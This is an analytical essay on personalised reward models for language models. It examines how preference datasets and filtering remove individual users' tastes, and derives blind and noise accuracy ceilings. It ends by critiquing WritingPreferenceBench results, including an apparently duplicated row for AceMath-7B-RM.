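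In a verifiable pair, by contrast, one answer is correct whoever is asked. Suppose the prompt is "A coat costs £60 after a 25% discount. What did it cost before?" One answer gives £80, and the other adds 25% to the sale price and gives £75. The first is right because 0.75 × 80 = 60. The loss falls as the correct answer's score rises further above the other's, so training strengthens whatever helps the model recognise the correct answer. That skill is useful for any reader on the next discount problem.

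Suppose a prompt asks for a message for a retiring colleague's card. One answer is "No more Mondays. Enjoy it!" and the other is three warm sentences about years of working together. Ruth picks the first and Tomas the second. If the training data includes both labels, a model that doesn't take the user as an input minimizes its loss by scoring the two messages equally, which matches neither person's preference. Its average loss on these two labels can't fall below −log 0.5, about 0.69, however long it trains.

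Usually the outcome is worse, because a typical record holds only one label per pair. If that label is Ruth's, training on it pushes the model towards scoring short messages higher for everybody. If Ruth's and Tomas's labels were both recorded with their names, the model could learn something about each of them from the same pair. A taste pair's usefulness for personalisation therefore depends on both the answers and the record of who chose.

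### How the person disappears

RM-R1's training records have no field for who preferred the chosen answer, and in most cases a model made the choice, not a person. ArmoRM labelled the Magpie pairs and GPT-4 labelled the OffsetBias pairs, and these two sets together make up 83% of the Skywork-Reward collection.

Personalisation also needs many judgements by the same person. For Skywork-Reward-V2, fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, an average of roughly 4,000 or more each. But these labels would reveal little about the annotators' tastes even with names attached, because a language model first listed the qualities a good answer should have and wrote a guideline for choosing between each pair. The annotators corrected these where necessary and then judged by them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this protocol may not fully capture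 minority preferences.

The annotators focused on pairs that the language model had classed as objective and uncontroversial, and discarded any pair where they could not determine a preference. Then, in each round of labelling, the researchers trained a reward model, found the human-verified pairs it got wrong, and retrieved similar unlabelled pairs. Several language models judged each retrieved pair repeatedly, with human-verified examples in the prompt, and the researchers merged the results across models.

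They filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labour, using a method called consistency filtering. They trained a "gold" reward model on only the human-verified labels, then kept a pair only if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the earlier rounds.

Voting and filtering both remove disagreement. Suppose 30% of people prefer short answers to a certain type of question and the rest prefer long ones. If one randomly chosen person labels each pair, 30% of the labels favour the short answer. If five people vote on each pair, the short answer wins only 16% of the time, and with 25 voters, it wins 2% of the time.

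A filter can remove the minority's labels completely. A reward model trained on the single-label data predicts the long answer for every pair of this type. If the filter then drops each pair whose label contradicts the prediction, only labels that favour long answers remain. The filtered data contains no evidence that anyone wanted a short answer, so when a model is trained on it, the gap between the scores can grow without limit.

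In an experimental version, Liu and colleagues also added discarded pairs to the training data with their labels reversed, which raised the average score of their 8-billion-parameter model on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. If Ruth's choice of a short answer were among those pairs, the model would be trained as if she had chosen the long one.

Filtering is still reasonable for a general-purpose model, because many of the discarded labels were presumably mistakes. In an earlier test, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought almost no improvement, while filtered data brought steady gains. Reported agreement was also 86% on the pairs the filter kept and 92% on those it reversed. But if the standard is a shared guideline, high agreement does not distinguish a careless label from an unusual preference.

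Other developers treat disagreement as error too. When Chen and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain a sample of preference labels, about a quarter of its explanations reached the wrong answer, mainly on harder chat tasks. They gave those cases to OpenAI's o3 along with the recorded labels, and o3 wrote reasoning that led to those labels. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) draws about 109,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, Math-DPO-10K, Code-Preference-Pairs and a newer human-labelled set, HelpSteer3, and discards any pair on which a large Qwen model disagrees with the label. For reinforcement learning, it then keeps only pairs that the partly trained model judges correctly in two to six of eight attempts. This excludes pairs the model almost always gets wrong, and unusual but genuine preferences would probably be among them.

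Keeping the disagreement in the data would not be enough to solve the problem. In early trials, Liu and colleagues found that reward models trained on a mix of opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant features, such as text formatting. Adding a written description of what was wanted to each pair helped to avoid this. They give no figures and call the finding under-studied, but it fits the retirement card example, where contradictory labels become usable once the input includes the information that explains them. They also cite concurrent work in which more training data improved the learning of objective preferences but not of subjective ones. One would expect this if much of the subjective data combined different people's choices without identifying who made them.

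### Data that keep the person

PRISM was collected differently from the general mixtures at almost every step. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 English-speaking participants from many countries first described their background and what they wanted from a language model, then held 8,011 conversations with various models and scored the responses. The dataset has 68,371 scored responses, about 46 per participant, each linked to the participant's pseudonymous ID and profile. The researchers sought out value-laden and controversial topics, where they expected people to disagree.

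Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, also records who made each choice. Its published set of 33,000 conversations comes from 13,383 users, an average of 2.5 each, so most users provide too little data to infer their preferences.

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) turned both datasets into a test of personalised reward models. PRISM participants scored several responses at once on a scale up to 100, so the researchers paired every response with every other from the same turn and dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 10%. Four responses scored 90, 70, 65 and 20, for example, would produce six pairs, five of which would be kept. Because these pairs share responses, they contain less information than five separate choices.

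The researchers then kept users with at least five pairs and had GPT-4o-mini select prompts for which personal taste was likely to matter. Finally, they kept only the pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. This is the reverse of consistency filtering, but it also has a weakness, because models may disagree either when people's tastes differ or when the two answers are almost equally good and the choice is close to random.

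| Dataset after filtering | Users | Median pairs per user | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 723 | 22 | 16,705 |
| Chatbot Arena | 131 | 7 | 1,338 |

Fewer than 1% of the Chatbot Arena users were kept. The two sets have 18,043 pairs in total, and Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on about 1,400 times as many. The 7 or 22 pairs from Ruth matter most for predicting her next choice.

LaMP-QA, a benchmark for personalised question answering, has user histories made up of each person's earlier questions rather than their choices between answers, so it has no number of judgements per user to compare with these figures. The questions can still show what someone is interested in or already knows.

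### Does mathematics do harm?

A reward model cannot learn a particular person's preferences from a training mixture that contains no personal data. A separate claim is that the mathematical data in the mixture makes the model worse at learning those preferences when someone supplies the information. This is plausible, because a model trained to find a single right answer might be slow to learn that a question can have two.

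The study that comes closest to asserting this is by Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PREFDISCO*. They tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on problems from ten benchmarks, ranging from competition mathematics to social situations. Each problem came with simulated users who had hidden preferences about the explanation, such as how much jargon it should use. Every model answered under three conditions:

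- baseline, with the problem alone
- discovery, in which the model could question the user for up to five turns
- oracle, with the user's full preference profile in the prompt

Language models graded each answer against the user's preferences, weighted by importance. The score for discovery is

100 × (discovery − baseline) / (oracle − baseline)

so 0 means that asking questions brought no benefit and 100 means that it worked as well as having the profile. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark, or 29%, the score was negative, which means that the attempt to personalise produced an answer that suited the user less well than the generic one. The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better.

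Personalising also lowered average accuracy, from 65.2% at baseline to 61.8% with the profile and 60.1% in discovery. Accuracy fell most on AIME, a mathematics competition, by 12.1%, but rose by 5.4% on CommonsenseQA, a test of common-sense questions. The researchers conjecture that reinforcement learning on mathematics limits models to a narrow set of solution paths, which fail when a user needs a different approach, such as an explanation without calculus.

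However, the experiment did not vary how much mathematics the models were trained on, and the detailed results fit the conjecture badly. Discovery scores were negative for 10 of the 21 models on the MATH-500 mathematics problems, 6 on CommonsenseQA, and only 5 on the harder AIME problems. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, o3-mini had negative scores on nine of the ten benchmarks and o4-mini on none. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, had them on five. If training on reasoning were the main cause, o4-mini should not have done best.

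PREFDISCO also tests models that write answers. These models have to solve the problem and adapt the explanation at the same time, while a reward model only has to compare two finished answers. A loss of accuracy when solving a competition problem under a user's constraints is therefore weak evidence of whether a reward model can tell which of two correct solutions Ruth would prefer.

The RM-R1 experiments bear more directly on reward models. Chen and colleagues built one 7-billion-parameter version from an ordinary Qwen chat model and another from a Qwen model already trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the version built from the reasoning model scored 88.9% on chat and 66.2% on harder chat, while the other scored 94.1% and 74.6%. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors, the reasoning version was 17 points ahead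 in mathematics and 2.6 points behind in chat, according to figures listed by Chen, Zhao and colleagues.

Heavy reasoning training may therefore weaken a small model's ability to judge conversation. At 32 billion parameters, the difference nearly disappears. Both versions score 95.3% on chat, and their scores on harder chat differ by 2.8 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training at either size, because only the versions built on chat models were also trained on about 8,700 worked examples of judging from Claude and o3, which alone could explain their lead.

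Reasoning before the verdict, as distinct from earlier training on mathematics, seems to help slightly or make no difference. *Reward Reasoning Model* compares RRM-7B with a model that had the same base and training pairs but gave its verdict without reasoning first. RRM-7B scored 10.5 points higher on RewardBench's reasoning questions, 1.7 higher on chat and 4.8 lower on safety. On PandaLM Test, where human labels cover qualities such as clarity and formality, RRM-7B scored 72.9% and the other model 70.3%.

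These benchmarks measure shared ideas of quality, so a model could do well on them and still fail to predict one person's choices. But RM-R1-7B and RRM-7B scored between 87% and 90% on personal style in the PersRM-R1 experiment, so their training on mathematics probably did not seriously harm their ability to judge it.

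## How accurate a reward model can be without knowing the user

RM-R1-7B and RRM-7B received a writing sample. A reward model with no information about the user has a maximum accuracy that better training data cannot raise.

### The blind ceiling

A reward model that doesn't know the user ranks two answers to a prompt the same way for everyone, so it can be right for at most the share of users who prefer the more popular answer. If that share is p, which is at least one half, the model is right for a share p of users when it ranks the popular answer higher and 1 − p when it ranks it lower. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a model that picks the popular answer with probability q is right with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), which is never more than p.

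The blind ceiling for a set of pairs is the average of p across them. Suppose a test has three pairs. On the first, 95% of users prefer the same answer, on the second 70% do, and on the third users split evenly. The ceiling is (95 + 70 + 50) / 3, or 71.7%. A model reaches it by choosing the majority's answer on the first two pairs and either answer on the third.

The ceiling depends on the users and the pairs, not on the model. Replacing the third pair with a verifiable one that every user gets right raises the ceiling to 88.3%, even though the users' tastes stay the same. A reward model that scores 95% on mathematics and 68% on taste may be equally close to its ceiling on each. The ceiling is an average over users, so accuracy is lower for those who often side with the minority.

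Prompts, however, carry hints about the people who write them. Someone who asks for an explanation "in one line, please" has revealed something about their taste. So p should be the share among people who would send that exact prompt, which may be higher than the share among all users.

### What pooled training learns

Suppose that 60% of users prefer a long answer to a short one, and that developers train a scalar model on everyone's labels together. The loss is lowest where σ(gap) equals the share who chose the long answer, so the gap between the two scores settles at ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The model ranks the long answer higher and is wrong for 40% of users. More labels reduce the standard error of the estimated gap, which is roughly 1/√(n × 0.6 × 0.4), from 0.20 with 100 labels to 0.02 with 10,000, but the error rate stays at 40%. Best-of-N selection makes the result worse for the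 minority because it always returns the higher-scoring answer, however small the gap.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a more general result. They assume a finite number of groups, preferences that follow Bradley and Terry's formula, rewards computed from features of bounded size, and enough data to ignore sampling error. The pooled fit then settles on the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by size. The distance between the parameters of the pooled reward and those that would fit one particular group is at least

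ε(1 − η) / 4D

where η is the group's share of the population, D is the bound on the features, and ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With only two groups and one pair of answers, ε is the difference between the shares of each group that prefer the first answer. The factor 1 − η is 0.6 for a group that makes up 40% of users and 0.4 for the other 60%, so the guaranteed mismatch is half as large again for the minority.

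A second theorem extends this to the policy model, trained with the usual drift term. A policy trained on the pooled reward scores lower on a group's own reward than a policy trained for that group, by at least a constant times ε(1 − η)/β². Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. It rules out a single score r(x, y) that suits every group, but it does not apply to a score that also depends on the user, r(x, y | user).

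A reward model trained on many people's pooled choices can even be less accurate than the best possible model that doesn't know the user. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who made the choice. They prove that, with hidden context, pooled training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a finite set of answers, a score function that can take any form, and a penalty on large scores.

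Suppose a question has a long, a medium and a short answer. Sixty per cent of users prefer them in that order, and the rest prefer the medium answer, then the short, then the long.

| Answer | Beats long | Beats medium | Beats short | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Short | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Pooled training ranks the medium answer first, although 60% of users prefer the long one to it. Without knowing the user, a model can score at most 73.3% on the three pairs, but the pooled model scores only 66.7% because it gets long against medium wrong for most users. A scalar model could reach 73.3% by ranking the answers long, medium, short, so the shortfall comes from the loss function, not the architecture. Ranking the medium answer first may still be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last.

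Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US grants for students from poorer families. If including the information makes 80% of users worse off by one unit and the others better off by ten, the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out. The researchers prove that no method using only anonymous comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit.

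They also prove that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if the variation caused by hidden context is independent across answers and has the same distribution for each, as might be true of random slips of judgment. Preferences about length don't meet this condition, because someone who likes short answers more than most people do tends to like long ones less.

### A missing input

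Without information about the user, scalar, generative and reasoning reward models of any size all face the same limit on accuracy. A low score on personal preferences from a model that lacks this information is therefore not, by itself, evidence for Li and colleagues' premise that the model's architecture is unsuitable.

Siththaranjan and colleagues changed the output by building distributional models, which predict a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range can signal disagreement. They trained these models on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, without marking which was which. In one version, the share of variation that the model could explain was 0.89 and 0.77 on the separate sets but only 0.53 on the mixture, a drop that signalled missing information. Yet its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 68.4%, compared with 68.2% for a standard model trained on the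 same mixture. Predicting a range can therefore show that people disagree about an answer without showing which side Ruth is on.

The model needs an input that describes the user, and a language model can take one as text, such as a description of Ruth placed before the prompt. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, measured how much difference such text can make. They collected 10,794 votes from Chatbot Arena on creative and everyday prompts. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o wrote one set of criteria that would favour the first answer and another that would favour the second. Each pair with a clear winner became two test items, one whose correct answer matched the original vote and one whose correct answer reversed it.

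Without the criteria, a model must average 50% on such mirrored items. In a test on new topics, Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose language model, scored 59.5% on the original items and 40.5% on the reversed ones. After fine-tuning without the criteria, it scored 64.6% and 35.4%. With the criteria in the prompt and no further training, it scored 86.2% and 78.6%. Wang and colleagues' user-blind models also scored about 50% (48 to 50%) on simulated users with opposed preferences.

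Real user information would probably help less than these criteria did. GPT-4o wrote the criteria after reading both answers, so they addressed the point on which the answers differed, which a profile of Ruth might not mention. When Jia and colleagues removed, added or replaced some of the criteria, accuracy on the reversed items fell to between 68% and 73%. But Qwen3-4B had the same weights with and without the criteria, so only its input limited it to 50% without them.

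Architecture may still matter once a model has the relevant information. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-4B with the criteria. The version that read both answers together averaged about 95%, while the one that scored each answer separately, as a scalar reward model does, averaged 71%. They argue that a criterion such as "detailed" only makes sense in comparison with another answer. The gap may be smaller when the information does not come from a side-by-side comparison. General-purpose judges such as RM-R1 already read both answers together.

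### The noise ceiling

Even a reward model with complete information about a user could not predict all of that user's choices, because people do not always choose the same way twice. The noise ceiling is the highest accuracy any model could reach given this inconsistency.

Suppose Ruth judges the same pairs in two sessions and makes the same choice 82% of the time. Assume that she has a usual preference on each pair, and that in each session she departs from it with probability e, independently of the other session. Her two choices match if she follows her usual preference both times or departs from it both times:

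agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

With e = 0.1, this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Each choice is therefore "wrong" 10% of the time, and a model that always predicts her usual preference is right 90% of the time. Solving the equation for any level of agreement gives

ceiling = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

The formula assumes that Ruth is equally unreliable on every pair. Suppose instead that she is certain about 64% of the pairs and tosses a coin on the other 36%. She still agrees with herself 64 + 18 = 82% of the time, but now no model can be right more than 82% of the time. For a given level of agreement, the formula gives the highest possible ceiling, and the lowest possible ceiling is equal to the agreement itself.

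Preference datasets rarely contain repeated choices. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, where one answer used personal information about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 choices without seeing what they had chosen before.

| First choice | Same answer preferred again | Highest possible ceiling |
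|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 85% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 71% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 80% |

The last column applies the formula above. On this evidence, a perfect personalised model would be right on between 68% and 80% of such choices. With only 75 choices, the margin of error on the agreement is about 11 points, and more if some of the ten people were much more consistent than others. The measure also counts a switch to "about the same" as a disagreement, so agreement would probably have been higher if people had been forced to choose. Agreement was still well below the 90% that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, suggested as a likely upper limit on people's consistency, without repeated judgments to measure it.

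Sometimes there may be no usual preference to depart from. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines near-identical exchanges in PRISM that the same person scored more than once. In 136 of 683 such cases, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Scores may drift more than choices between two answers do, but few people are likely to have a settled opinion of a greeting. If two users disagree about a pair of answers on which neither has a settled opinion, a personalised model has nothing to learn from their disagreement.

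The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. People who remember their first choice may simply repeat it, though this is probably a minor problem, judging by an experiment described in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026). Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot answers and then had to justify their choices, but on some trials the page instead showed them the answer they had rejected. They failed to notice in 91% of 200 such cases. A more serious problem is that the presentation of a pair can sway the choice. If the layout favours one answer in both sessions, the person will look consistent for a reason unrelated to taste.

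Dong and colleagues point out that the room for personalisation lies between the blind ceiling, which is the best accuracy a model can achieve without user information, and the noise ceiling, which is set by how consistent users are. When users split evenly on a pair of answers, the blind ceiling is 50%. The noise ceiling is 100% if half of them always choose one answer and half always choose the other, but 50% if every user chooses at random. Telling these cases apart requires repeated choices, or other choices by the same people.

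How much personalisation can improve accuracy varies greatly between datasets. Dong and colleagues computed how often a majority vote matches each user's own choice. For five people who compared summaries of Reddit posts, the match was 81 to 87%, so even with a noise ceiling of 90%, personalisation could add only 3 to 9 points. For the simulated users in the P-SOUPS dataset, whose designers gave them opposing preferences, the match was 51 to 59%. Simulated users never contradict themselves, so personalisation could add more than 40 points. The 81 to 87% range probably slightly overestimates how accurate a model can be without knowing the user, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

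### How much real users differ

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 chatbots separately for each of the 115 Chatbot Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes. They then correlated each user's ranking with the overall one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.04 when they fitted the Bradley-Terry model to each user's votes, and 0.43 when they used Elo ratings, a system from chess that adjusts two players' ratings after each game. They conclude that a single leaderboard misleads most users.

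Both averages come from the same votes, so the difference between them comes from the method, not the users. There are also very few votes per user. Users had submitted 59 queries on average, which gives each of 20 chatbots about six comparisons, and a win rate from six comparisons has a standard error of about 20 points. The 20 chatbots form 190 possible pairs, roughly three for every vote. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) estimates that reliably detecting which of two models people prefer takes about 26 decisive votes for a typical well-sampled Arena pair and nearly 400 for the closest tenth of pairs.

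If a chatbot has won all of its few comparisons, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit pushes its estimated strength towards infinity, while an Elo rating moves by at most 32 points per vote and so stays near its starting value. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley-Terry fit may capture subtler preferences, but it seems more likely that it captures more noise. An average so close to zero may even indicate a fitting problem.

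Noise alone could also explain a correlation of 0.43. Suppose that Ruth's true ranking is the same as the crowd's, but she cast so few votes that two such batches would give rankings that correlate at only 0.2. Her measured ranking would then correlate with the crowd's at about √0.2, or 0.45. To rule this out, one could split each user's votes in half and compare the two rankings, but the main text of the study reports no such check.

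The study does offer some evidence of real differences between users. A neural network that saw the topics and style of a user's queries predicted that user's Elo ratings with 35% less error than predicting the average, and the Bradley-Terry ratings with 12% less. However, the test covered only 18 users, and the researchers had picked the network designs that did best on those same 18. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking* proposes a better way to handle limited data, estimating all the judges' rankings jointly so that each departs from the consensus only as far as the votes support.

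Agreement between people estimates the blind ceiling more directly. The noise ceiling formula also applies here, with two users in place of two sessions. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that experts comparing research reports agreed 71.4% of the time, and treats this as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels. But a model that always predicts the more popular choice can exceed the agreement rate. If 80% of people prefer one answer, two of them agree only 68% of the time (0.64 + 0.04), while the model is right for 80% of people. An agreement rate of 71.4% is compatible with a blind ceiling from 71.4% to 82.7%.

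Estimating p directly from a handful of votes errs in the other direction, making the ceiling too high. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgments of AI-generated graphics, averages the majority's share of five votes across all pairs to get a ceiling of 74.1%. Because one side always gets at least three of the five votes, this method would give a ceiling of 68.8% even if designers chose at random, when the true ceiling would be 50%.

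Jia and colleagues also tested seven general-purpose reward models on the original votes, without any criteria. The limits above help to interpret the results. The table compares the models' accuracy in per cent on these everyday subjective questions with their scores on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mostly tests correctness.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
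| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 68.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 66.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 66.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 71.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT-RM-RB2 | 68.2 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 64.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 59.0 | 62.3 |

The seven models' scores span 25 points on RewardBench 2 but less than 9 on the subjective questions, where the model that comes last on the benchmark beats three of the others. This would be expected if all seven were near a ceiling of about 70% on accuracy without knowing the user. Jia and colleagues read it that way, citing earlier findings that people agree on 70 to 80% of preference labels. By the formula, though, agreement in that range allows a ceiling anywhere from 70% to 89%. The data cannot narrow this range because each pair has only one user's vote, which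 leaves p unknown for every pair.

The lower-scoring models also seem not to have reached the ceiling. Two of the Skywork models start from Llama-3.1-8B, and the newer one scores 6.6 points higher on the subjective questions. Neither had any information about the users, so the improvement must have come from training. The newer model's training data has a much smaller share of mathematics, which should help if Li and colleagues' premise is right, but it is also about 300 times larger, so the comparison cannot show which of the two changes helped.

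## Test pairs that differ only in taste

The Chatbot Arena votes behind those scores reflect taste, but voters also mark answers down for mistakes, padding and clumsy sentences. A reward model that detects these faults will match many votes without having learned anything about taste. Suppose Ruth picks the one-line answer about boiling water over a long explanation that wrongly gives the boiling point at 3,000 metres as 80 °C. She may have wanted brevity, or she may have noticed the error. To measure taste, a tester needs pairs in which both answers are equally correct, equally fluent and about equally long.

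### Keeping everything else equal

The simplest way to control length is to drop every pair whose answers differ in length by more than, say, 10%. If that would remove too many pairs, the tester can keep them all and compute balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on pairs where the preferred answer is longer and the accuracy on pairs where it is shorter. If the preferred answer is longer in 65% of pairs, a model that always picks the longer answer has an accuracy of 65% but a balanced accuracy of (100 + 0) / 2 = 50%. On the same pairs, a model that gets 80% right when the preferred answer is longer and 45% right when it is shorter has an accuracy of 67.8% and a balanced accuracy of 62.5%.

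Length is one of many surface features that can reveal which answer was preferred. To look for others, a tester can train a simple style-only classifier on counts of words, headings, bullet points and punctuation marks, without the text itself. Accuracy of 50% on new pairs is no better than chance and means the classifier could not use those counts to predict the preferred answer. If it reaches 65%, a reward model could also reach 65% from the same counts.

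To control for fluency, one language model paraphrases both answers in the same register, which removes most of the habits of the models that wrote them. If a reward model's ranking then changes although the content is the same, the ranking depended on the wording. Paraphrasing can also remove the difference in taste that the pair is meant to test. If Ruth chose an answer for its dry humour, a neutral rewrite removes that humour.

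*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) used more tightly controlled pairs in a test of factual errors. It inserted a false statement into a long text and a similar but true statement at the same place in a copy, so the two texts differed in almost nothing else. Researchers could test taste the same way, by inserting a joke into one copy and a plain remark into the other.

Tests of generative models also need to control for the order of the answers. Xu, Liu and colleagues reversed the order on several benchmarks in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). On one test of instruction following, RRM-7B scored 75.8% with the answers in one order and 29.6% in the other. For RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, the RM-R1 version built on an ordinary chat model, the largest difference was 11.9 points. *EnGRICH* (2026) addresses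 this problem by judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results.

Matching every pair of answers for length would hide the difference between Ruth and Tomas, because length is what they disagree about. The solution is to keep the unequal pair and use it twice, once with Ruth's label and once with Tomas's, as in Jia and colleagues' mirrored items.

### How WritingPreferenceBench selects its pairs

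*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark meant to test taste in creative writing. It has 1,200 pairs of answers in English and 600 in Chinese. The prompts cover 51 categories, from poems and fantasy stories to slogans and product manuals. Two writing instructors drafted an outline for each category, Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts, and 20 language models wrote five answers to each prompt. Automated screening then removed about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear violations of the prompt.

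Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the remaining answers from 0 (fundamentally flawed) through 1 (formulaic) and 2 (competent) to 3 (creative). Before that, they had eight hours of training, which included 50 practice examples and group discussion of disagreements. A pair entered the benchmark only if it met three conditions:

- at least two of three annotators ranked the answers the same way
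- the scores differed by at least one point
- the pair showed no confounding difference, such as a large gap in length

The labels therefore record agreement among people trained to apply one standard, and pairs on which their tastes diverged were excluded. This makes the benchmark unsuitable for measuring personal preferences. It also means that a model needs no information about the user to predict the labels, so a low score must result from the model's training, its architecture or the quality of the labels.

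The length control did not work well. Preferred answers in English average 1,450 words, 73% more than the 840 for rejected ones. If no preferred answer had been more than 20% longer than its partner, the averages could not have differed by more than 20%, so some pairs must have very unequal lengths. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792 words, and the standard deviation is three times as large for preferred answers (1,802 against 593), so a minority of very long preferred answers probably accounts for much of the gap. Ying and colleagues see the wider spread as a sign of creative work, but it still allows a reward model to use length instead of creativity to choose between answers. They do not report how often the longer answer wins. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of the pairs and describes them as length-matched.

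The paired answers may also differ in correctness. The annotators' full guidelines allow a score of 1 for an answer in the wrong language or with awkward word choice, and they list grammar and following the prompt among the general criteria. In the Chinese pairs, the median rejected answer scored 1. Some pairs may therefore contrast a good answer with a faulty one, which should have made the test easier for models trained to find faults.

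### Twenty-one models

Ying and colleagues tested seven reward models and 14 general language models acting as judges. The table gives the percentage accuracy of all seven reward models and, for comparison, two of the judges. Every model judged the answers without information about a user.

| Model | Kind | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
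| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | reasoning | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | reasoning | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | reasoning | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | general judge | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| OpenAI o3-high | general judge | 48.1 | 42.0 |

Over both languages, the scalar models average 52.7% and the 14 judges average 53.9%. Ying and colleagues contrast these averages with the 81.8% of "generative reward models" and conclude that a model may need to reason in writing before it can judge subjective quality.

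But 81.8% is the best generative reward model's score in its better language. The three generative models average 67.0% in English and 62.1% in Chinese, compared with 52.3% and 53.1% for the scalar models. The gap between the averages is 15 points in English and 9 in Chinese, rather than 29. Without RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, the generative average in English drops to 59.7%, below the score of the scalar model RM-Mistral-7B.

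The results for the 14 judges are also evidence against the conclusion, since the judges are generative models too. Several of them reason before answering, and Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between reasoning ability and accuracy. RM-R1 differs from the judges in that its developers trained it on preference pairs, but they did the same for its two weaker versions.

Some of the low scores are too far from 50% to be called "near chance". On 1,200 English pairs, a model that guesses has a standard error of 1.4 points, so RM-Mistral-7B's 62.6% is more than eight standard errors above chance. OpenAI's o3-high scored 42% in Chinese, almost four standard errors below chance. Guessing would be very unlikely to produce a score that low, so o3-high must have consistently preferred some quality that the annotators disliked, or that went along with one they disliked.

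Ying and colleagues give too much attention to scores for single genres. They cite AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry as a catastrophic failure, but nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which implies that the genre has only 11 pairs. AceMath got two of them right, and Skywork-Gemma, which scored 81.8%, got nine. With 11 pairs, the score of a model that guessed at random would have a standard error of 15 points.

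The same arithmetic shows that the judges and the reward models were not tested on the same set of pairs. On Chinese non-fiction, the reward models' scores are consistent with a set of 47 pairs and the judges' scores with a set of 59, although Ying and colleagues write that they used the full dataset throughout. The averages of 52.7% and 53.9% are therefore not strictly comparable.

### AceMath's missing result

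AceMath-7B-RM is the only model in the table trained on mathematics pairs alone, so its score should be the most direct test of the premise that such data leave a reward model unable to judge taste. But its English result is unusable because it nearly duplicates that of Skywork-Gemma, an unrelated model. The two models have the same average and, to one decimal place, the same score in seven of the eight genres, including 21.7% on scripts and 33.9% on fiction. In the eighth genre, functional documents, AceMath has 48.0% and Skywork-Gemma has 49.0%. Someone probably copied one model's row over the other's. The January 2026 revision of the paper still has both rows, and the project page for *Beyond Correctness* also lists an average of 46.8% for both models.

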